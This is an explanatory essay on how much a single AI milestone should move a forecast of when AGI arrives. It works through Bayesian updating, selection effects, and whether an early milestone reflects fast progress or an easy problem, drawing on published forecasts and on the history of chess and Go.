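# How much should a single AI milestone move a forecast of AGI?

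## What is being asked when a new AI result arrives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Researchers, companies and governments forecast when it will arrive, and their forecasts differ by decades. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 might read that an AI system has done something she thought was years away, such as proving a famous theorem or running a shop at a profit with no human manager. She could bring her date forward by a month, a year or five years, and thoughtful people would defend each choice.

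Before she can choose, she has to be clear about what "2035" stood for.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first meets a stated definition of AGI. The single year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the median date for the first "general AI system" was November 2030 in one reading from 2026, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That range extends nearly six years after the median but less than three years before it. Lopsided forecasts like this are normal because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time.

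The early tail of a forecast, which covers arrival much sooner than the median, deserves separate attention because a result can change it a great deal while barely moving the median. Suppose our forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 15% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2035. After the morning's news, she gives a 10% probability to a new scenario in which AGI certainly arrives by the end of 2030 and has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Her chance for 2028 becomes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%, which is just over double what it was. Her median comes forward by only nine or ten months (if she spreads the probability between 2030 and 2035 evenly). Someone who looked only at her median would miss a change that matters to anyone planning for AGI by 2028.

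New results can also lower the probability of very short timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress during 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, and very short timelines (under three years to the full automation of AI research) looked about half as likely to him as before.

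### The same result, two definitions

A forecaster also has to say what counts as AGI, and definitions differ in ways that matter here. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The criteria for Metaculus's general AI question, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, include a two-hour conversation in which skilled judges try to identify the machine, a 90% score on a broad set of exam questions, and a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

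Now suppose the surprising result is a mathematical proof. Our forecaster had expected AI to match top experts at cognitive work in 2033 and to assemble the model car in 2035. After seeing the proof, she brings the cognitive date forward to 2031. Her date for the Metaculus definition hardly moves, because AI must meet every condition and she still expects the car to come last. It moves a little because in some of the futures she considers, AI assembles the car before it matches the experts. She might also believe that expert-level AI would soon solve robotics, but that is a further claim, and the proof alone doesn't establish it.

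Some definitions cover more than ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In one survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. A striking proof is evidence about capability, but it provides very little direct evidence about how fast hospitals or building firms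 will change the way they work.

### Milestones, trends and updates

A milestone is a single, checkable achievement by an AI system, such as a gold-medal score in a competition or a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had already named. An aggregate trend is the path over time of a measure that pools many tasks or benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Two such measures are often cited in arguments about timelines. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR, is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. At the 50% rate, a model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take that person five hours.

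An update is the change in a forecast after new evidence. In mid-March 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was September 2032. It later moved to November 2030, an update of about 22 months. Forecasters can also describe an update in words, as Wiblin did in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 podcast episode. In January, he would have been "pretty shocked" to see fully automated AI research in 2027 but could imagine it in 2028. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found 2028 plausible.

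A published forecast can also change for reasons unrelated to new AI achievements. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates in April 2026 partly because they had switched to a new version of METR's measurements and reanalyzed old data points. Both are good reasons to change a forecast, but neither shows how much a new achievement should move one.

### Three ways to respond

Some forecasters give most weight to specific, surprising results. They reason that a pooled measure tends to rise smoothly whatever happens in any one field, whereas a result that a forecaster had expected to take another ten years shows that her picture of AI is wrong somewhere. They care most about results that people had named beforehand as warning signs, because these can't have been picked afterwards to make a point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, reasoned this way when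 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his remarks. Yudkowsky expects methods that produce such a proof to work on anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. The day after a striking result, a forecaster of this kind reconsiders her whole timeline and asks what else the new ability would make possible. She may raise her probability of early AGI considerably without waiting for new benchmark scores.

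Others would rather watch the pooled trend. Opinion about AI swings wildly from one season to the next, largely in response to single good or bad results, but according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, AI has "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". Watching the trend guards against overreacting to disappointing results as well as exciting ones. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was right on the existing trend, although the public took it for a flop. On this view, a forecaster already expects steady progress to keep producing impressive results, though she can't say in advance which ones will come first. When one arrives, she therefore compares the model's scores with her trend line. If they lie on the line, she keeps her forecast date for AGI. If they lie well above it, and the next few models' scores do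 too, she redraws the line and moves the date to match.

On the difficulty view, a milestone mostly corrects an estimate of how hard the task was. People judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it themselves, but AI systems have different strengths. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about unit distances. Wiblin relays three explanations from mathematicians for why no human had done it first. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so they had spent little time trying to refute it. The disproof also borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, which suits a system with encyclopedic knowledge. Finally, the work was so tedious that one mathematician who had tried the same approach gave up. These explanations suggest the problem was easier for AI than its fame implied, and they have little bearing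 on a task like running a café. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A forecaster who holds the difficulty view would lower her estimate of how hard this problem and others like it are for AI, and would expect more such results soon, but would leave her date for AGI roughly unchanged.

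### Where the positions meet and where they part

Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. Wiblin watches the Epoch index more than any other number, yet he explains away a mathematical result as someone with the difficulty view would. He also sees the arrival of useful AI agents about a year earlier than he expected as a reason to shorten his timeline.

The views can also be combined in one forecast, with a trend setting the rate of progress and judgments about single results helping to set the endpoint. For Kokotajlo and colleagues, the endpoint is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The trend in time horizons gives the rate but not the endpoint. A later post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), acknowledges that it is unclear what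 time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, so forecasters have to use their judgment. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks (at an 80% success rate) because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, the change moves the forecast about six months earlier on a simple exponential trend.

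A surprising result is sometimes a data point on the trend. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she predicted a best time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time reached about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored roughly 12 hours, and although the uncertainty was very large (5.3 to 66 hours), by early March she felt her forecast was much too conservative. That one score changed her view, and a forecaster from either of the first two camps could have accepted her reasoning.

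A more dramatic case came in November, when METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's own contribution had sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their models had given a speed-up that large by then less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expected that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive during 2027. Previously, the one with the earliest forecast had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. Among their evidence, they named the METR report as the biggest single source of the change. People who forecast from trends will change their forecasts a lot in response to one piece of news if it is about the speed of the trend.

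The positions lead to different forecasts when a striking result comes from a model whose general scores are about what everyone expected, in a field where AI was already strong. A forecaster who gives most weight to specific results may move her AGI date by years. One who follows the trend leaves it unchanged. One who holds the difficulty view might move it by a month or two, in case the task needed some ability that matters elsewhere.

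Even there, the disagreement is about how far the forecast should move. Wiblin counted five developments in the first half of 2026 that pointed to earlier AGI and one that pointed to later AGI. METR's time horizons had grown as he expected, and he called the geometry result ambiguous. Together, these developments shortened his timeline by about one year. He also named single results that would move his forecast more. One is a model solving a mathematical problem through a sudden flash of insight, an ability nobody trains models directly to have. Another is a profit at either the San Francisco shop or the Stockholm café that the company Andon Labs has put under AI management; both were losing money in July. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose such triggers in advance, and suggest as one example an AI system that completes a several-week software project on its own.

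Almost nobody argues that a forecaster should ignore a new AI result on principle. People disagree about how many months or years it should move her forecast. That amount depends on how much more she would have expected the result if AGI were close than if it were far away.

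## When is a surprising result evidence about arrival dates?

Suppose our forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2045, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. She is watching to see whether a chain of ten shops, run by an AI system with no human managers, makes a profit in 2027. She thinks the chance of this is 20% if AGI arrives before 2030, 10% if it arrives between 2030 and 2045, and 5% if it arrives later or never.

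In early 2028 the accounts come out, and the shops have made money. What should she now believe?

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule tells her how to change her probabilities after new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds between two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

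The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Our forecaster gave "before 2030" and "after 2045" a 30% chance each, so the odds between them started even. The shops' profit was four times as probable under "before 2030" (20% against 5%), so the odds are now 4 to 1. The odds between "before 2030" and "2030 to 2045" started at 3 to 4. The likelihood ratio for that pair is 2, so the odds are now 6 to 4.

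She multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a profit (30 × 20, 40 × 10 and 30 × 5), then divides each product by the sum of all three to get percentages. The last column of this table covers a year in which the shops fail to make a profit, and she calculates it the same way using the chances of failure (80%, 90% and 95%).

| AGI arrives | Before the news | Chance of a profit | After a profit | After no profit |
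|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 20% | 52% | 27% |
| 2030 to 2045 | 40% | 10% | 35% | 41% |
| Later or never | 30% | 5% | 13% | 32% |

The profit moved her median from the middle of 2037, assuming she had spread the 40% evenly over its fifteen years, to late 2029. That is a very large move for a result she thought would probably not happen even if AGI was close. The size of the move depends on the ratios between her three chances, so if she had halved them all, to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, a profit would have moved her by the same amount.

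Alan Turing used this ratio in his codebreaking during the Second World War to judge how strongly an intercepted message supported a guess. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with him, recommends in *Weight of Evidence* taking the ratio's logarithm, because separate pieces of evidence then add instead of multiplying, as long as they are independent under each hypothesis. Turing's unit was the deciban, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest amount of evidence a person can perceive. One deciban in favor of AGI before 2030 would raise our forecaster's 30% to about 35%, and the shops' profit was worth about four decibans.

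Good also argued that people often find it easier to judge a likelihood ratio than the two probabilities that go into it. He had juries in mind, since the exact details of any crime are extremely improbable whoever committed it. Similarly, a forecaster may find it hard to say whether a ten-shop chain has a 20% or a 12% chance of success, but may have a fair idea that success is several times more likely if AGI is two years away than if it is further off.

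### Improbable results that change nothing

We can compare the news about the shops with news that an AI-written song has reached number one in Iceland and Peru in the same week. Our forecaster would have given this a 2% chance of happening in 2027 whether AGI was coming before 2030, by 2045 or never, because it depends on musical taste in those two countries.

We can measure how surprising a result is in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. One bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads, and two bits are as surprising as two heads in a row. The shops' profit had an average probability of 11.5% across her three hypotheses, which is 3.1 bits of surprise. The song was more surprising, at 5.6 bits, but it doesn't change her forecast because it had the same 2% probability under each hypothesis. When she multiplies 30, 40 and 30 by 2% and divides by the total, she gets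 30, 40 and 30 back.

Some researchers define surprise so that this can't happen. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a study of what draws people's eyes on a screen, Itti and Baldi measure surprise by how far an observation moves the observer's beliefs. They warn that an observation can be very improbable under each of two hypotheses and still carry almost no information about which is right. Their example is a shower of randomly colored pixels. Each frame is a new pattern, but after a moment the viewer has nothing more to learn from them. Their unit is the "wow", which is a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis. On this scale, the song would score zero and the shops about 0.2 wows.

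How surprising a result feels is a poor guide to how much it should move a forecast of AGI. Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact deserves surprise when it is both unexpected and significant to the person who learns it. The exact distance between your face and your screen, for example, is something you didn't expect, but learning it wouldn't surprise you. If they are right, a mathematician who has spent twenty years on a conjecture has good reason to be more shaken by an AI proof of it than a baker is, but some of that extra shock comes from what the problem means to her, which isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

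### What it means when nothing happens

If a profit would shorten our forecaster's timeline, then the lack of one has to lengthen it. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives this rule its name and illustrates it with witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how the courts reasoned. A wicked life showed that a woman was a witch, and a good life showed it too, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Probability theory doesn't allow this. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible result E:

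P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

So her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after the news, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. For AGI before 2030, that average is 11.5% × 52.2% + 88.5% × 27.1%, which is 30%. If she expected the news to raise her 30% on average, she should have raised it already.

There is an 11.5% chance of a profit, which would add 22 percentage points. The other 88.5% of the time, the lack of a profit would subtract just under 3 points and move her median about eleven months later, to the spring of 2038.

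The lack of a profit is about 0.6 decibans of evidence against AGI before 2030, less than Good thought a person could perceive, so it is easy to leave out. But suppose the forecaster had been watching for five results like this one in different industries, each with the same chances and related only through the date of AGI. There is a 57% chance that none of the five happens, and if none does, her probability of AGI before 2030 should fall from 30% to 17%. A forecaster who goes by feel will respond to each success and overlook each non-event, so her dates will creep earlier even if AI is progressing exactly as she expected.

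Good reports a theorem of Turing's that describes the same balance: the likelihood ratio in favor of a false hypothesis is, on average, exactly 1. Suppose AGI will arrive after 2045. There is still a 5% chance that the shops make a profit, which would multiply her odds of the early date by 4. In the other 95% of cases, the lack of a profit multiplies those odds by about 0.84. The average is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84, or about 1, so the misleading successes balance out only if she also counts the failures.

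The same news can reasonably move people's forecasts in different directions, depending on where they started. In 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models had been doubling about every seven months for six years, with some signs of a faster recent pace. In the discussion under *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, one forecaster suggested that people who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower it a little. He thought people at 20 to 25%, like himself, should stay about where they were, and people at 10% or less should probably go up.

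Two people can agree completely about what a result means and still move their forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose a reported trend had a 30% chance of appearing if AGI was coming by 2027, a 40% chance if it was coming in the decade after that, and a 10% chance if it was coming later still. Someone who started at 50%, 40% and 10% for those dates would drop to 47% for AGI by 2027, because the trend was a bit slower than they expected. Someone who started at 10%, 20% and 70% would rise to 17%, because it was much faster than they expected.

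### Narrow descriptions

Any result becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, compares two dice, each rolled ten times, that produce the sequences 1642346124 and 5555555555. A fair die has the same chance of producing either sequence, about one in 60 million, but only the fives make us suspicious.

The difference is that a loaded die would make the fives far more probable, whereas no ordinary way of loading a die favors 1642346124. A die loaded to land on five nine times out of ten would produce ten fives in a row about 35% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favor of loading is about 21 million. Even someone who believed that only one die in a million was loaded this way should now give odds of about 21 to 1 that her die is.

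Suppose the newspaper reports that the shops' profit was $412,306. This exact figure might be 100,000 times less probable than "a profit", whatever the date of AGI, so it adds almost 17 bits of surprise but leaves the likelihood ratios at 4 and 2.

Some details matter, such as "with no human managers". Without it, the news would be that a chain of shops that uses AI made money, which we'd expect in 2027 regardless of when AGI arrives. A detail is worth including if its probability depends on when AGI arrives, and a forecaster can test this by asking whether she'd expect the detail more if AGI were close.

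The philosopher Paul Horwich built this idea into his definition of surprise. An improbable event is surprising, he wrote, only if it makes us substantially less confident in the assumptions that made it seem improbable. He suggested that this happens when an alternative we had thought implausible would have made the event highly probable. As Baras reads him, Horwich doesn't think an event deserves extra weight for being surprising once we have counted how far it favors one hypothesis over another.

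Baras shows with a small calculation that an event can lower confidence in a belief even if the alternative didn't make the event highly probable. In the example, someone is 90% confident in a belief when an event occurs that had a 0.5% chance if the belief was false and one-ninth of that chance if it was true. Their confidence falls to 50%. Similarly, a result that nobody predicted can move an AGI forecast a long way if it was much more probable under one view than under another.

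### Choosing the result afterwards

So far our forecaster has known in advance which result she was waiting for. But she usually hears about a result because somebody found it striking enough to report. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a paper from Epoch AI, addresses a complaint about AI solutions to open problems that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can work out the success rate without knowing how many problems AI systems attempted.

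Results look different when failed attempts are counted too. In early 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a success rate of 1 to 2% in a database of AI attempts at problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Later that year, Epoch AI gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem on its own set. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. In a much larger effort, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups, or roughly nine for every hundred problems. The problems and budgets were too different for these figures to form a trend, but each figure is more useful to a forecaster than a list of the problems solved.

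To see how much the missing number can matter, imagine 20 open problems. AI has a 10% chance of solving each one this year if AGI is close, and a 5% chance if AGI is far off. A forecaster reads that AI has solved problem 7.

- If problem 7 was the only one she was watching, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of AGI being close.
- If she would have read about whichever problem AI happened to solve, she has learned only that it solved at least one of the 20. The chance of that is 88% if AGI is close and 64% if it is far off, so the ratio is about 1.4. With 100 problems it would be about 1.006, which is no evidence at all.
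- If she then learns that AI failed on the other 19, the ratio falls to about 0.7. The year's results now favor AGI being far off, even though the headline was true.

A forecaster who multiplies the likelihood ratios for several headlines repeats the mistake with each one. Three solved problems picked from a hundred would appear to give a combined likelihood ratio of 8. Selection matters less when the result would have been close to impossible if AGI were far off, because even a large number of attempts wouldn't have produced it.

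This is the main reason to name results in advance. Once our forecaster has written down "ten shops, no human managers, a profit in 2027", she can't swap in a single shop that did well, or a café. If the shops lose money, she has to count the failure. But naming a result doesn't make it informative. Even if she had predicted the song, it wouldn't have been evidence about AGI. And if a thousand people each write down a few predictions, some of the unlikely ones will come true, and those are the ones we'll hear about. We therefore have to keep a record of everyone's predictions, including the ones that fail.

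Before the result is known, a forecaster should write down both a description of it and the probability she gives it. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth accepted that an outcome can properly raise our estimate of how likely it had been. If we draw two red balls and two blue from an urn of unknown mix, we give blue a 50% chance on the next draw, and if blue comes up we should think the urn probably holds more blue than we supposed. But they believed that in real life the raised estimate often reflects little more than a "knew it all along" attitude. A forecaster with this attitude will remember having thought the result was likely anyway, and she'll update too little. If she chooses the description afterwards, she'll usually update too much. A dated note of the description and her probability protects her from both errors, which is why the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky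 recorded their disagreement about the Mathematical Olympiad years before it was settled.

### When every hypothesis made the result improbable

All of this assumes that one of the forecaster's hypotheses is roughly right. They may all be wrong, and that possibility is the best argument for taking surprise seriously in its own right.

Suppose an AI system designs a battery in 2027 that stores twice as much energy as any on the market. Our forecaster had given this a 2% chance under each of her three hypotheses, because she believed that slow laboratory work would hold up battery research however good AI became. It seems she should now change her forecast, even though the arithmetic we used for the song would leave it the same. Unlike the song, which was a fluke, the battery suggests that she has misunderstood something about what AI can do.

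Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether she's entitled to that suspicion. Good cites Joseph Berkson, who argued in 1942 that an improbable result is no evidence against a hypothesis unless someone can suggest an alternative that would make it more probable. But Baras thinks a belief may lose support before anyone has an alternative to it, if we have good reason to expect one to turn up. Bayes' rule can't represent this, because it only updates hypotheses that already have a probability.

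A forecaster can get around the problem by adding a vague hypothesis. Suppose she had given a 5% chance to "my picture of AI is badly wrong", and guessed that the battery had a 20% chance of appearing in that case. The other 95% stays with her three original hypotheses, under which the battery had a 2% chance of appearing. After the battery appears, the probability that her picture is badly wrong is (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 34%.

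The weak point is the guess of 20%. If she had guessed 4%, the answer would be just under 10%. A high guess is also hard to defend, because the probability of a hypothesis as vague as "I'm wrong somewhere" is spread across every odd thing that might happen, which leaves little for any one of them.

Several surprises are better evidence than one. If a forecaster makes 50 independent predictions at 2% each and her probabilities are right, there is a 64% chance that at least one comes true, so a single surprise shouldn't alarm her. The chance that six or more come true is about 1 in 2,000. In practice the predictions won't be fully independent, since one good new model could produce several of the results at once, so six surprises are weaker evidence than that figure suggests. They would still give her strong reason to think her error bars were too narrow.

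### Shorter or only wider?

Suppose that, because of the battery, she now thinks there is a 34% chance that her picture is wrong. How this changes her forecast date for AGI depends on what she would believe instead.

If she has no idea which way she erred, she could move probability from the middle to both ends, say 40% before 2030, 20% between 2030 and 2045, and 40% later. Mixing this with her original forecast gives about 33% for each period, and her median stays in the middle of 2037. If she thinks any error came from underestimating AI, she could instead give the three periods 60%, 30% and 10%. The mixture is then about 40%, 37% and 23%, and her median moves about three and a half years earlier, to around the start of 2034.

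There is a good case for the shorter timeline, because the battery came earlier than she thought possible and it's odd to respond by raising the chance that AGI comes after 2045. A result that is improbable under every hypothesis is also rarely equally improbable under each. If she had thought harder, she might have given the battery 2% if AGI was coming before 2030, 0.5% if it was coming by 2045 and 0.1% if it was coming later. The surprise would then be nearly 7 bits, and the new probabilities would be 72%, 24% and 4%. Something similar happened when METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues. All their models had given such a large speed-up a low probability, but the slower models had done no better than the aggressive ones, and the forecasters brought their dates forward.

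Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.1% chance, and the whole update in that example depends on the difference. Our forecaster also has some reason to widen her forecast in both directions. Her reasons for doubting very late dates came from the same understanding of AI that just led her to a bad prediction, so she should trust them less too. And she is more likely to hear about a battery that arrived ten years early than about one that is running late. Widening alone would still raise the probability she gives to very early dates, even if the median stayed the same.

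By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about half the time horizon that Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. She raised that forecast to over 100 hours, well beyond her earlier 80th percentile. She also wrote that for the first time she saw no "solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out the full automation of AI research soon. But she still put the probability of that happening by the end of 2026 at 10%, as she had in January. Since then, other forecasters had told her that 10% seemed a bit high, and the new result made it seem about right again. She still thought that research called for judgment and creativity that AI systems lacked.

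Our forecaster likewise needs to work out which of her beliefs the battery undermines. If she underestimated how fast AI is improving, she should make her other forecast dates earlier too, but if she only overestimated how hard it is to design a battery, she can leave most of them unchanged.

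## Does an early milestone mean fast progress or an easy problem?

An AI system reaches a milestone when it is capable enough for the task, but nobody can measure how difficult a task is for AI until some system has done it. So when a system reaches a milestone earlier than forecast, the forecaster may have underestimated AI's capability, overestimated the task's difficulty, or both.

Suppose a forecaster scores capability in points. She believes that the best AI systems gain 10 points a year and that a certain theorem is 90 points beyond them, so she expects a proof in nine years. An AI system proves it this week. Perhaps AI was 90 points more capable than she thought, in which case it is nine years ahead of her forecast and she should move her AGI date nine years earlier. Or perhaps she was right about AI's capability and the theorem was 90 points easier than it looked, in which case she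 has no reason to change her AGI date.

People who hold the difficulty view think that when AI proves a famous theorem earlier than expected, the main reason is usually that the theorem was easier than forecasters thought. This is reasonable, because forecasters can check their estimates of AI's general capability against new test scores every few months, but until AI proves the theorem, they have little except failed human attempts to judge its difficulty by.

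### Dividing up nine years

We can put numbers on this with a small model:

milestone date (M) = shared pace + the milestone's own difficulty

AGI date (A) = shared pace + AGI's own difficulty

The shared pace is how many years AI as a whole is ahead of or behind the forecaster's expectations, and it moves the dates of the milestone and AGI by the same amount. A task's own difficulty is the date, also in years, when AI would master it if the whole field progressed exactly as she expects.

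She is unsure of all three quantities. We can describe her uncertainty with standard deviations, where the truth lies within one standard deviation of her best guess about two-thirds of the time. Say she has a standard deviation of 3 years for the pace and 8 years for each difficulty. After the milestone arrives, her AGI date should move by:

expected shift in A = Cov(A, M) / Var(M) × surprise in years

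Var(M) is the variance of the milestone date, its standard deviation squared. If her errors about pace and difficulty are unrelated, their variances add, so Var(M) is 3² + 8², or 73. Cov(A, M), the covariance, measures how strongly the two dates move together. Both dates depend on the pace, which contributes 3², or 9. If the two difficulties are also related, we add their correlation times 8 × 8. The correlation is 0 if learning one difficulty wouldn't help her estimate the other, and 1 if it would let her work out the other exactly. The formula is exact when all the uncertainties follow bell curves.

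Here is how far a milestone that arrives nine years early moves her AGI date:

| Correlation between the two difficulties | Cov(A, M) | AGI date comes forward by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.1 years |
| 0.3 | 28.2 | 3.5 years |
| 0.8 | 60.2 | 7.4 years |

The inputs are illustrative. In every row, she should attribute about 1.1 of the nine years to a faster pace and the other 7.9 to an easier theorem. The rows differ only in how much those 7.9 years should change her estimate of AGI's difficulty. At a correlation of 0.8, she subtracts 0.8 × 7.9, or 6.3 years, from her AGI forecast because AGI also looks easier, and another 1.1 years for the faster pace. She can therefore agree that the theorem was easier than expected and still bring her AGI forecast forward by more than seven years.

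So the difficulty view assumes that forecasters know the pace of AI fairly well and that a milestone's difficulty is weak evidence of AGI's difficulty. Either assumption could be wrong. If our forecaster's standard deviation for the pace were 6 years instead of 3, a nine-year surprise would move her AGI date by 3.2 years even if the two difficulties were unrelated. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is a reason to think forecasters knew the pace less well than they supposed.

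Someone who changes her forecast a lot after a single result has to believe that the pace is very uncertain, that the two difficulties are closely related, or that she had a good idea of the task's difficulty beforehand. If the standard deviations are swapped, to 6 years for pace and 3 for each difficulty, the forecast shifts by 7.2 years even with no correlation between the difficulties. Trend-followers can accept the whole model and still prefer to average over many tasks, so that their errors about each task's difficulty partly cancel out.

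The model is crude in two ways, which have opposite effects on the size of the shift. First, it moves near and distant dates by the same number of years. If AI is improving twice as fast as she thought, a task she expected in nine years comes in four and a half, and one she expected in twenty comes in ten, so a distant AGI date should move further than the table suggests. Second, its bell curves include dates that have already passed. A curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 8.5 years implies a 12% chance that AGI arrived by the end of 2026. Excluding past dates reduces the largest shift in the table from 7.4 years to about 7.

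All of this assumes that she was watching one theorem. Suppose she had instead been watching five, expecting them all to be proved around the same date, with the same 8-year uncertainty about each one's difficulty. Even if AI progresses exactly as fast as she expects, the first of the five will be proved about nine years early on average. With a hundred theorems, the first will be proved about twenty years early. A forecaster who hears only about the first proof will keep concluding that AI is ahead of schedule, when the proof came early because she had overestimated that theorem's difficulty more than any other's.

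Yudkowsky accepts this point about earlier results. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he writes that before the Riemann proof, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was "selectively picking off" famous problems that turned out to be easier for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem. That addresses the concern about selection, but it doesn't show that the problem was hard for AI. People had also named chess in advance, and they named the Riemann hypothesis largely because mathematicians had found it hard.

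### Chess and Go

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a prediction from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book. Hofstadter wrote that programs might one day be able to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", capable of getting bored with chess and asking to talk about poetry. In the model's terms, he put the correlation between the difficulty of chess and the difficulty of AGI close to 1.

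In February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match. In a New York Times report on the reaction, which ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter revised his opinion of chess rather than of machines. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. He now thought a computer could play it without deep thinking, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He said a machine that plays chess better than we do mattered no more to him than a pocket calculator that adds better than we do.

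This was a complete statement of the difficulty view, made thirty years ago. Simon didn't share it, and was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking. But he admitted that he had misjudged how a computer would reach that level of chess. He had expected it to pick out the promising moves as a grandmaster does, and brute calculation turned out to matter far more.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that only a year earlier he had told his introductory AI class it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. The win came about thirty years later than Simon had forecast, but years earlier than McDermott had. Anyone who puts a surprise into the formula first has to specify whose expectations it surprised.

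McDermott also noticed how many people were rushing to say that the win had no bearing on the future of AI. They were mostly right about timing, since AGI did not follow in the next few years. Deep Blue hadn't brought it closer because all the program could do was produce an extraordinarily good next move, and nobody could apply that to another task. As Davis points out, it couldn't tell a user whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate is.

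In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking what the next test, or "new arbitrary measure", would be. He suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without setting off an audit. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* reports that in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years, or longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. It also reports that the New York Times wrote that such a win would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing".

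People had better reason to choose Go as a milestone than chess, because they chose Go for being a game computers played badly. A Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found a simple rule for telling who is ahead. According to Hut, a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every program available at the time after a few months.

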